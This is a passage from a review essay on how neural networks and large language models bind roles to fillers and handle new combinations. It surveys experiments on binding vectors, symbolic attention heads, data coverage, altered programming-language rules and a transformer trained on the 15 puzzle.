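A vector that makes the model answer "Cal" might contain the answer itself rather than a direct pointer to it. To test this, the researchers copied the vector from one text into another that did not contain the first text's answer. The model did not give that answer, as we would expect if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer, the model did give the first text's answer.

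Experiments that blocked attention gave further support for this. In questions that relied on the pointer, the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the word after it, so in our example "map" in the question could no longer retrieve the pointer to Bob. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent. In questions that relied on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90 per cent when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every item in the list.

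All this evidence is causal, and the design varies each word independently of its place in the list. The pairings were arbitrary, but the words were common, such as "John", "guitar" and "medicine".

### How a small transformer learns to bind

The models above had already finished training, but Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer with 38 million weights from its random starting state as it learned to read short programs that assign numbers to letters. If 1 stands for Ann and 2 for Bob, our example becomes `k = 1`, `m = 2`, and the question is `#m:`. A letter can also refer to another letter. After `c = m`, the answer to `#c:` is 2, because m is 2. Each program had 16 assignments, including other chains as distractions, and a question that took one to four steps like this to answer.

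Training went through three phases, and five further runs with other random starting weights followed the same course.

| Training steps | Correct answers (%) | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12 | To answer with a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56 | To give the number on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99, finally over 99.9 | To follow the chain of assignments |

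The shortcut in the second phase worked well because long chains usually began near the top of the program. To find out what replaced it, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied vectors from the altered run into the original one. If a copied vector made the network output the new number, that vector carried the value. In layers 6 to 9 the value moved from one assignment in the chain to the next, and around layer 10 it reached the letter in the question.

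But when the answer was on line 1, the network still mostly used its shortcut, sending the number straight to the end of the program in the first layers instead of following the chain. This made no difference on ordinary test programs, which all had the same length. In programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on line 1 but stayed high if it was further down. When the answer came after the first two lines, the network could also follow chains of up to 13 steps, although it had trained on no more than four. The 99.9 per cent score did not reveal that the network used two methods, only one of which worked outside the training distribution.

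Wu and colleagues also found that letters and numbers occupied separate parts of the hidden vectors. Swapping only the number part had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the letter part did so 87 per cent. The letters act as roles and the numbers as fillers, so this is causal evidence that the network encodes roles and fillers separately.

They then trained another network on programs that left out a tenth of the possible pairings of letters and numbers. These programs might never assign 7 to k, for example, though they assigned other values to k and 7 to other letters. This network did as well as the original on a test that included the missing pairings. This is a true test of held-out combinations, which the experiments on finished language models lack. But every letter and digit had appeared in training, as had most of their pairings, so the result shows that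 the network can handle missing pairings of familiar symbols, not that it can handle a new symbol.

When Wu and colleagues used a probe to read all the current assignments from a single vector, it got at most 31 per cent of the values right. They infer that the network tracks only the assignments it needs. That goes too far, because the question comes last and the network can't attend to later text, so the vectors for the earlier lines can't depend on which letter the question will be about. It is more likely that the network keeps the assignments spread over many vectors and never collects them in one place.

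### Heads that treat words as symbols

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for symbols in Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights. It uses the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's study of infants, but with randomly chosen words. Our example could be adapted so that the model has to complete "Bob map" after "Cal pen Cal" and "Ann key Ann". The answer is "Bob" under the ABA rule, but would be "map" after two ABB examples. The model got 95 per cent of these problems right, and nothing it had learned about the individual words could have helped.

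Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three kinds of attention head:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example. The second "Ann" matches the first word, so these heads label it as an A, largely regardless of which word it is.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the sequence of labels. Both examples ended in an A, so the next word should be an A too.
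3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that is the A in the unfinished example, which is "Bob".

To separate a word's identity from its label, the researchers compared examples such as "Ann key Ann" and "key Ann Ann". Both end in "Ann", but "Ann" is labelled A in the first (ABA) and B in the second (ABB). Copying the output of the early and middle heads from one text into another changed the model's answer in the way expected from the labels. Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after nearly all of them were off.

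Fodor and Pylyshyn could cite this as support, because the model seems to succeed by using something like variables. But it also counts against the claim that such variables have to be built in. The labels are not perfectly abstract, since the output of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The random words used as fillers came from the model's own vocabulary, so only their combinations were almost certainly new.

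### Words that change roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on similar patterns, which let them control which words appeared in which role. In one condition, half the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The test swapped the roles, so every word appeared in a role it had never had in training.

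The result depended on vocabulary size. With 100 words, networks trained in this way failed the reversed test, although they did well on new examples that kept words in their familiar roles. They could solve those by learning which words belonged to which role. With much larger vocabularies, the networks generalised well even when every word had kept to one role during training. Learning thousands of separate facts about words is presumably harder than learning to compare them.

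Li and Webb also measured how much the networks relied on abstract labels. They averaged the hidden vectors for the example's third word, separately for many ABA texts and many ABB texts. Then, in a new text, they subtracted one average and added the other, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with binding vectors. If the network uses a label independent of the word, it should then follow the opposite rule.

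| Training data | Answers that switched to the opposite rule (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0 |
| 100,000 different examples | 100 |
| 50 words | 0 |
| 100 words | 5 |
| 500 words or more | Close to 100 |
| 100 words and ten rules instead of two | 95 |

More varied data led to more abstract labels. Networks with 50 or 100 words also developed the labels eventually, but only long after they began answering correctly.

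However, some networks with large vocabularies apparently handled words in new roles without using the kind of label that this edit can change. When every word kept to one role in training, the edit almost never worked, compared with 98 per cent of the time when words changed roles freely. These networks must have had vocabularies of more than 100 words, since with 100 words the edit rarely worked even when words changed roles freely. Yet networks with large vocabularies passed the reversed test.

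The design of the network mattered less than the data. Even a plain network without attention switched rules 100 per cent of the time with 10,000 words, though it needed about twice as many training steps to reach its best accuracy. In a second task, which linked people to attributes as in our example, both types of network learned binding vectors. This supports the view that the right training is enough. But the small transformers developed only the first of the three kinds of head found in Llama 3, so these experiments explain only part of what happens in large models.

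### Who did what to whom

Linking "Bob" to "map" requires less than understanding a sentence in which either of two people could have done something to the other. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, studied thematic roles, such as the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted upon). They started from 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two variants:

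- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same thematic roles but different syntax.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same syntax but reversed roles.

Both variants mention the author first, so the order of the two nouns can't favour either. In all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the vector for the original sentence was closer to the vector for the variant with reversed roles. People instead rated the variant describing the same event as more similar to the original.

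The comparison is uneven because people judged similarity, while the researchers measured the angle between two vectors. The passive sentence also contains the extra words "was" and "by", which could move its vector away from the original's regardless of how the model represents roles. The result shows that syntax influences these vectors more than thematic roles do, but it doesn't settle whether the vectors encode those roles.

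Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same roles. They used twelve sentence structures, including "It was the milk that the man gave the woman", and tested each classifier on two structures withheld from its training. Classifiers that took hidden vectors as input were mostly less than 60 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for the best layer, which was in GPT-2, ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which structures they withheld.

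Attention patterns were more informative. Using one attention head in BERT, the classifier reached 79 per cent. In most of the structures, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in that head. For comparison, about 70 per cent of people rated sentences with the same roles as more similar. The researchers could test attention only in BERT, because the other models can't attend to later words.

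This study varied roles and syntax independently, but its evidence is not causal because nobody edited the vectors or the attention head to see whether the models' output changed. It also included no new words. The models are old, and none had the additional training on human feedback that chatbots receive.

These results may differ from those on binding vectors partly because the researchers examined vectors at different positions in the text. In three of the four models, Denning and colleagues used the vector for the full stop. McCoy and colleagues also found that this vector mainly records word order. Binding vectors are attached to the names and objects themselves, and in GPT-OSS information about structure was spread over many words. A model can therefore represent who did what without storing this in a single vector for the whole sentence.

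## Why structured representations do not guarantee correct new combinations

McCoy and colleagues found vectors built from shared parts in nearly every network they analysed. They point out that this makes the long record of failures on tests like SCAN puzzling, because such vectors ought to help a network with new combinations.

The puzzle is smaller than it was when COGS appeared in 2020, because transformers trained for longer usually handle its known words in new positions, though not its new arrangements of phrases. The evidence for structured representations and the evidence for failures on new combinations also come mostly from different networks. McCoy and colleagues analysed networks that did their tasks well, and did not check whether networks that fail on COGS have the same structure.

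### A vector for "queen"

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop structured vectors only for the combinations that occur in their training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors appeared to follow rules such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen.

With made-up numbers, "man" might be (0, 1), "woman" (0, −1) and "king" (1, 1). Calculating "king" − "man" + "woman" then gives (1, −1), which is where training would put "queen". But word2vec is just a lookup table, and nothing in its design gives related words related vectors. The pattern arises because the training text uses all four words in suitable contexts. If the text never contained "queen", training could not move that word's vector to (1, −1), even if the other three fit the pattern. Later research cast doubt on how well word2vec follows such rules, so McCoy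 and colleagues present this example only as a possibility in principle.

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained simple networks in which something similar does happen. As an illustration, a network could learn a map using a vector for each place and each kind of step: east, north and north-east. It learns a fact by adjusting the vectors until the starting place plus the step equals the destination. A north-east step should equal an east step plus a north step, but the network has to learn this from the facts.

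In one experiment, the training facts included all three kinds of step, but the north-east facts linked different places from the others, so the network could fit every fact without following the rule. Rydel then either continued training on the same facts or added one north-east fact that joined the two ends of an east-then-north path. The table shows the percentage of withheld north-east facts that the networks got right after 2,000 more rounds of training.

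| Network | Same facts | One linking fact added |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 10.9 | 77.4 |
| Two layers | 3.2 | 100 |
| Three layers | 2.6 | 100 |

Rydel also shows mathematically that when the facts do not determine some aspect of the lookup table's vectors, training leaves that aspect at its random starting value, as it would the vector for "queen".

Unlike word2vec, a transformer computes the vector for "hedgehog" as an object from the word's own vector and the surrounding words, using weights also trained on many other nouns. Those weights might produce a suitable vector for a word-role pair that never occurred in training. The word2vec example shows that a model can have structured vectors and still fail on new combinations, but McCoy and colleagues leave open whether this explains the failures of more complex networks.

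### Information that a transformer does not use

In the experiments of Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, a transformer failed although its vectors for new combinations contained the right information. The parts were six modules, each a table of weights for a small network. A hidden code z selected some modules and set their proportions, and their weighted sum,

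W = Σ zₘθₘ,

defined a mathematical function. Here θₘ is module m and zₘ is its proportion. The transformer received examples of the function's inputs and outputs, then had to predict the output for another input. It never received z. Some sets of modules never occurred together in training.

The transformer did fairly well on familiar sets and failed on the withheld ones. Yet a linear decoder that Kobayashi and colleagues had trained only on familiar sets could read z from the transformer's hidden vectors even for withheld sets. The vectors for new combinations therefore followed the familiar pattern, which should be missing under the "queen" explanation. Vegner and colleagues make the general point that a network with systematic representations can still behave unsystematically if a later stage is not systematic.

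Kobayashi and colleagues then added a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The transformer's output served only as a code, from which the hypernetwork built a small network to compute the answer. This version generalised to the withheld sets. The plain transformer had learned a less powerful shortcut, although it could in principle have done the same as the hypernetwork. The researchers show how to set the weights of a simplified transformer by hand so that it carries out the hypernetwork's calculation.

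Other tests confirmed that only the modified version had specialised in combining modules. It failed completely on functions not built from the six modules, while the plain transformer had modest success. It also generalised much worse when the training data never mixed certain groups of modules, whereas the plain transformer was almost unaffected.

The added part copies the procedure that generated the tasks, so the designers had supplied the right form of calculation. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) reports less success with a bottleneck meant to make a transformer work out the hidden code before answering. The bottleneck extracted the right codes, but later processing did not use them well, and the modified transformers generally did no better out of distribution than unmodified ones. Apparently, a separate code is not enough,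 and the part that uses it must also have a suitable form.

The decoding result also needs caution. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks whose inputs depended on two hidden variables. With about 100 features or more, a probe recovered the variables from an untrained network with random weights as well as from a trained one. To distinguish the networks, they instead predicted the features from the variables. This accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the features of one trained network, but only about 20 per cent in a random one. Kobayashi and colleagues' decoder passed a harder test, which used combinations missing from the decoder's own training. But its success does not show how prominent the code was in the transformer's vectors, or whether later layers could easily use it.

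### When adding the parts gives the wrong answer

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study what a simple learner can do in the most favourable case, where the representations are already built from parts. The learner is a kernel model, which keeps its hidden vectors fixed and trains only a weighted sum of the numbers in them. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel models. The theory also assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

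For an input with two parts, z₁ and z₂, that occurred together in training, they prove that the model's output has the form

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The model's output is the sum of a value for each part, f₁(z₁) and f₂(z₂), and a correction for the pair. The corrections let the model fit any training data. A pair that never occurred in training has no correction, so the output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

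Whether this is right depends on the task. In the table, a café charges separately for the dish and the drink, and a hallway light with two switches is on (1) only when the switches are in different positions, a logical rule called exclusive-or. The last combination in each column is missing from training.

| Meal | Price | Switches | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and water | 3 | Down, down | 0 |
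| Soup and wine | 6 | Down, up | 1 |
| Stew and water | 5 | Up, down | 1 |
| Stew and wine (missing) | 8 | Up, up (missing) | 0 |
| Answer from adding the parts | 8 | | 2 |

Stew costs 2 more than soup, and wine costs 3 more than water, so stew and wine should cost 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. The same reasoning gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for the light, which is nearer to "on" than to "off", but the light is off. No values for the parts can fit the whole light column, because the first and last entries in any additive table have the same sum as the middle two. Both sums are 11 for the meals, but they are 0 and 2 for the light.

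The light is a slightly unfair test, because the three training cases fit equally well with a light that comes on when either switch is up. Lippl and Stachenfeld give a fairer example, in which the task is to classify whether two items belong to the same group. Someone told that A matches B and B matches C can infer that A matches C. A kernel model cannot generalise in this way, because whether two items match follows the exclusive-or pattern. But it can learn from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C, because this only requires assigning each item a size and comparing the sizes.

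Even on additive tasks, the corrections for familiar pairs cause trouble. Training spreads the work across all the available terms, so part of the answer ends up in f₁₂ and is lost when a new pair comes along. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one example, the parts stood for the numbers from −4 to 4, and training included only sums in which at least one number was 0. The model's answers to new sums were too small by the factor

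m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is how many numbers appeared with every other number in training, and S is how strongly the vectors encode each separate part. Here p was 1, because only 0 appeared with all the others. With S at 0.4, m is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the model answers 4 when the sum of 2 and 4 is 6. The leak disappears only when S is 0.5 and the vectors do not encode pairs at all. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89, so training on more combinations reduces the error.

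A model can also learn a shortcut that fails on new combinations. Suppose a cue tells the model whether to classify an object by its colour or by its shape, and the training data leave out every object whose colour indicates class 2 and whose shape indicates class 1. Always answering "class 1" for the colour cue and "class 2" for the shape cue is right two thirds of the time on the remaining data, but always wrong on the objects left out.

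Lippl and Stachenfeld tested versions of both tasks on image networks, including transformers, but did not test language models. The networks' answers to new sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error. On the hardest version of the cue task, the networks did worse than chance. The theory describes some real networks quite well, although these can change their hidden vectors during training, so the proof does not cover them.

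### How many combinations, and which ones

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. When the training images covered only a few combinations, four times as many images of the same combinations barely helped. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. Covering more combinations did help:

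| Combinations in training (%) | Properties a probe could read (%) | Vectors are sums of parts | Correct on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Under 80 | No | About chance |
| 25 to 75 | 100 | Partly | 60 to 80 per cent |
| Over 75 | 100 | Largely | Over 90 per cent on most datasets |

The middle row resembles Kobayashi and colleagues' result, because a probe could read properties that the network often got wrong. But Uselis and colleagues trained their probe on every combination, including those left out of the network's training. So the vectors for new combinations may have contained the information in an unfamiliar arrangement, which would fit the "queen" explanation.

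They also prove that, if the vectors are exact sums of independent parts, a classifier needs to see each colour and each shape in only two combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 of 10,000 combinations, or 2 per cent. A classifier can therefore use this structure after seeing very few combinations, although the networks in their experiments needed to see a broad range of them to develop it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) adds that a classifier may still assign a new combination to the wrong region, even if the vectors have a separate region for every combination.

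The combinations in training also have to be linked through shared features. Suppose that red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with stars and triangles. Each colour and shape occurs in two combinations, but a rule that adds a number for colour to a number for shape still doesn't determine the total for a red star. We could add 10 to the numbers for red and blue and subtract 10 from those for squares and circles without changing the total for any training example, but the total for a red star would rise by 10. One red star in the training data would remove this ambiguity, much as Rydel's linking fact did.

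Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, call this requirement connected support. They used tasks similar to Kobayashi and colleagues', but with simpler networks that had no attention and were given a description of the modules in use. When each task used up to three of 16 modules, the networks generalised almost perfectly to combinations withheld from training, whether the description was a list of numbers, a sentence or a set of examples. The number of tasks needed for training grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

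This success depended on the training data. Networks did worse if a module was missing, if some modules never mixed with the rest, or if a few modules were rare. A few very common modules did no harm. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the few tasks that include a rare module.

The share of possible combinations used in training does not by itself determine how well a network handles new ones. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned from a third of the possible commands, each made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. They succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the unfamiliar commands when there were 180 possible commands, but on only 29 per cent when there were 48. The larger vocabulary gave the robots 60 commands to learn from instead of 16, and more contexts for each word.

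The share of possible combinations a network must train on before it handles new ones reliably varies between networks. Uselis and colleagues' image networks needed over 75 per cent. By contrast, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers trained on 30 to 100 series of five operations could then handle nearly all of the 3,125 possible series. These transformers wrote out the result of each operation before starting the next. A transformer trained only on single operations could not combine them.

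### New series of operations that compute old functions

Coverage is easy to overestimate, because a combination of operations can look new but give the same result as a familiar one. For example, sorting the letters of a string and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking the most frequent letter and then sorting. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* describes such series of operations as "composition equivalent". A network that has learned one series may be able to answer the other without combining anything.

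To rule this out, the researchers used operations that replace each letter with another according to a random list, so that practically every series computes a different function. They trained small transformers on 80 per cent of the possible series of a given length and tested them on the rest. Transformers that gave only the final answer got 0 per cent right, even for series of two operations, while those that wrote out each intermediate result were nearly perfect.

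Adding an operation that does nothing made the direct-answer transformers nearly perfect too. Many test series now repeated a training series with that operation in a different place, such as "A, nothing, B" instead of "A, B, nothing".

With more natural operations, such as sorting and filtering, accuracy rose from 4 per cent when none of the test series of operations had an equivalent in the training data to 70 per cent when all of them did. The researchers counted two series as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1 per cent of inputs. When they raised this threshold to 95 per cent, accuracy on series with no equivalent was 84 per cent, because many of these series still gave the same output as a training series for some inputs.

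The researchers found the same effect when they trained Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy improved a lot if the training data included other programs that computed the same function, but only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random text did not change this pattern. This evidence is less conclusive because the researchers could not control how real programs differed in length and structure.

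Writing out intermediate results helps because it turns a new series of operations into familiar steps, each applying one known operation to a visible string. The training data still needs to cover the positions where the operations appear, since accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of transformer as the test positions moved further from the training positions. These results concern only outputs, so they do not show whether the direct-answer transformers failed to represent the intermediate results or failed to use them.

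### Whether more parameters can replace coverage

Larger networks generalised better in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments when they had enough data, even though a larger network can also memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of units a network needs to combine modules correctly grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially more. The general solution therefore needs fewer units when there are many modules, but they have no proof that training will find it.

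Redhardt and colleagues show that if some modules are never combined with the rest, different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training data. No network, however large, can identify the correct set from those data. Adding layers did not solve the problem for the direct-answer transformers either, as 12-layer versions behaved much like three-layer ones.

Uselis and colleagues found that image models pretrained on large datasets, such as CLIP and DINOv2, always did better on new combinations than networks trained from scratch. In a test that assumed additive vectors and used two combinations per value, the pretrained models identified some properties more than 90 per cent of the time but did much worse on others. Their accuracy still improved with training on more combinations.

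### Separating the explanations

No single explanation fits all these results. Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer seems to have had suitable vectors that it did not use, so the "queen" explanation cannot account for every failure. That explanation is more plausible where coverage is low. Redhardt and colleagues found that networks that generalised badly lost the information about which modules were in use, even when they received it directly as input. Other failures arise because the training data fit several rules equally well, and we can learn little from them about how a network represents anything.

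A more direct test would combine methods that have so far been used separately. Researchers would withhold some role–filler pairs from a network's own training and choose a task that the network then fails. They would fit a tensor product representation to the network's vectors for the pairs it was trained on, and use it to predict the vector for each withheld pair. They would then replace the network's own vector with the predicted one and check whether its answer changes.

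| Network's own vector | Answer with the predicted vector | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the prediction | Becomes correct | Structure formed only for familiar pairs |
| Close to the prediction | Stays wrong | Later stages do not use the structure |
| Far from the prediction | Stays wrong | Both problems, or a poor prediction |

To recognise a poor prediction, the researchers would also have to make the same replacement for familiar pairs left out of the fit. McCoy and colleagues have done this with DISCOVER, but the networks they analysed had been trained on all the pairs. Wu, Geiger and Millière withheld pairings of letters and numbers from a transformer's training, but the transformer handled them correctly, so there was no failure to explain.

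## How large language models handle new combinations

Only someone who controls the training data can run the last test. Outsiders can't remove the sentences in which "hedgehog" is an object from a large language model's training data, or even count them, so anyone who claims a combination is new to the model has to argue for it.

### Making sure that a combination is new

A model that solves a reasoning problem may have reasoned, or it may have reproduced something from its training text. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, note that huge training sets make it hard to tell which. This problem is called contamination when the training data contain the test questions or close variants of them, and close variants are harder to rule out. *Let’s teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) argues that most "held-out" examples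 in the literature look similar enough to the training text for a model to succeed by interpolating between known cases.

Ito and colleagues recommend problems that a formal system can generate in unlimited numbers. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so practically every sum of two such numbers is new as a whole. But the digits and the rule for carrying are familiar, so this kind of novelty is a weak test of generalisation. They therefore also want to control the structure of the problem, such as its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. The expression (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) has a depth of 2, because both additions can be done at once but the multiplication needs their results. A test can then use deeper expressions than those in the training data.

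For models that have already finished training, researchers usually take a familiar task and change it so that the training text no longer supplies the answer:

| Change | Familiar version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | A rose is a … | A blicket is a … |
| Altered rules | 6 + 2 gives 8 | The prompt redefines "+" as subtraction, so 6 + 2 gives 4 |
| Counterfactual task | 25 + 16 = 41, in base 10 | 25 + 16 = 42, in base 9 |
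| Renamed parts | Ann buys 3 pens at 2 euros each | Raj buys 7 cups at 4 euros each |
| Reversed facts | Who is Ann's mother? (Eve) | Who is Eve's daughter? |

A model may score lower on the changed version because it relied on memory for the familiar one, or because the changed version is harder, as base 9 is for people too. Renaming best separates these explanations, because a problem about Raj's cups needs the same arithmetic as one about Ann's pens. But it is also the least demanding test, since the structure of the problem stays the same.

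Early results were poor. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on familiar and counterfactual versions of the same tasks. In the same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. Marcus's argument about output weights suggests a reason. "Ann's mother is Eve" trains a network to produce "Eve" after "Ann's mother", but does not train it to produce "Ann" after "Eve". The curse affects facts stored in the weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, attention can retrieve "Ann" from the text, and models usually answer correctly.

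In 2024 a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, and many models lost accuracy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet. People coped with the shuffling much better than the models did. The models in all these experiments are now several generations old.

### When plus means minus

More recently, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on altered rules in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They wrote a small version of the programming language C, gave models a program along with the language's complete rules in formal notation, and asked for the final values of the program's variables.

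They also wrote two altered sets of rules. In the "swapped" set, operators exchange meanings in pairs: plus with minus, times with divide, less-than with greater-than, equals with not-equals, and "and" with "or". In the "new symbols" set, operators and keywords keep their ordinary meanings, but each is written as a character from Caucasian Albanian, a script that hardly ever occurs in text.

Here is a short program of the kind they used:

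`x = 6; y = 2; if (x > y) { z = x + y; } else { z = x * y; }`

Under the ordinary rules, 6 is greater than 2, so z is 6 + 2 = 8. Under the swapped rules, the condition tests whether 6 is less than 2. It isn't, so the program takes the second branch, where the asterisk means division, and z is 3. A model would answer 12 if it applied the swap only in the condition, and 4 if it applied it only in the branch.

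The table covers some of the eleven models and shows the percentage of programs each one got right. The programs were adapted by hand from coding exercises and had a median length of 19 lines. The last four models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Ordinary rules | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | 26 | 8 | 6 |
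| GPT-4o-mini, told to write out its steps | 78 | 38 | 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |

Every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols. Both tasks require the model to pair a symbol with an operation it doesn't normally stand for, but only a familiar symbol such as "+" already has a meaning. The main difficulty therefore seems to be that the old meaning interferes with the new one.

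Thimmaiah and colleagues checked that the models could read the notation. Most of the models matched formal rules, including the altered ones, to plain descriptions almost perfectly. They answered correctly when asked about the rule for "+" but didn't apply it. Writing out the steps tripled GPT-4o-mini's score under the ordinary rules but didn't improve it when meanings were swapped, presumably because the model carried out the wrong operations step by step.

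The researchers wrote the rules in two formal notations, and the table uses the coarser one. In the finer notation, with the same meanings swapped, QwQ's score fell from 71 to 7 per cent, while o3-mini's rose from 41 to 63. Both notations require the model to treat plus as minus, yet the scores differ, so neither notation measures that ability alone. Small transformers were similarly sensitive to the notation used in COGS.

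Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent in one notation and 98 in the other, so conflict with the training data is not an insuperable obstacle for a language model. It had more trouble with larger programs:

| Programs | Median lines | Ordinary rules | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand | 19 | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| Translated by a language model | 106 | 94 | 91 | 85 |
| Generated at random | 794 | 69 | 49 | 26 |

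Large programs are hard under any rules, but the drop in score from swapping meanings also grew, from 3 points to 43. The random programs have far more nesting than the translated ones, and their variables depend on one another in far more ways, so the model has much more to keep track of while applying the swapped meaning of "+". More chances to slip back into the ordinary meaning can't fully explain the larger drop, because the translated and random programs execute about the same number of steps (medians of 180 and 190).

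The hardest task was to write out the complete execution, with every rule applied and every intermediate state. The best score, again from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 35 per cent, even on the short programs. These programs take a median of 20 steps, and a model that independently got each step right 95 per cent of the time would still complete only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰) of 20-step executions without error. Gemini also did no worse here with swapped meanings than with ordinary ones, so the low score reflects the length and exactness of the task rather than interference from meanings learned in training.

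All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. The paper's title fits most of them, but the results in a single table range from 2 to 97 per cent, so the title can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

### Combining two skills

A new combination can also consist of two familiar skills. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a hidden number and returns 12 for the input 3. To find what it would return for 5, we have to work backwards to the hidden number, 4, and then forwards to the answer, 20. If we already know the hidden number, we need only the forward step.

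*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares these two kinds of question using computer code. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect when only the forward step was needed, but got fewer than half of the questions right when they also had to work backwards. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 10 per cent on the two-part questions if the code contained loops, although they could exceed 70 per cent on the forward step. The comparison doesn't show whether the models were bad at working backwards or could do both steps but failed to join them.

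Models can learn to combine functions they already know through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer is right, provided that the training problems require combinations. Yuan et al. (2026) found this in *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, where models had to predict the output of functions that transform strings of letters. Ordinary training to predict the next word, on the same data, did not have this effect. This supports Irie and Lake's view that networks need an incentive to practise a skill, and suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the examples. Reasoning models get a great deal of reinforcement learning, which may be one reason they did so much better with altered rules.

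### A puzzle one move from the end

We can more easily see what goes wrong when training misses a kind of case if we know what the network was trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a transformer only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training text lists the starting board, then the moves, then a full stop. An ordinary algorithm supplied the solutions to a million random boards.

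The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, so memorising boards would be useless. On 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards, the network played exactly the algorithm's moves, and on two more it found a different solution. Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from solved, and it made several wrong moves and lost. It did the same on a board that was already solved, instead of stopping. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97 per cent, so its confidence was no help in detecting them.

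Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards most likely included none. Yet every one of the million solutions passed through a board one move from solved, and the network had learned to finish from there. Nearly solved boards therefore occurred late in the training solutions but probably never at the start, much as a learner might meet "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence. The comparison isn't exact, because the training texts show only the starting board. The later boards are implicit in the moves, and the network may never have represented them as boards.

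Large language models train on much more varied text, so they won't necessarily have such a crude gap. But the example shows that a network can score 99.9 per cent on randomly chosen cases and still fail completely on a kind of case that random choice almost never produces. It also shows that what is easy for people is a poor guide to what is easy for a network.

### Proofs of open problems

Testing models on unsolved problems is another way to avoid contamination, because the solutions can't be in the training data. By late 2026, language models had solved several famous open problems.

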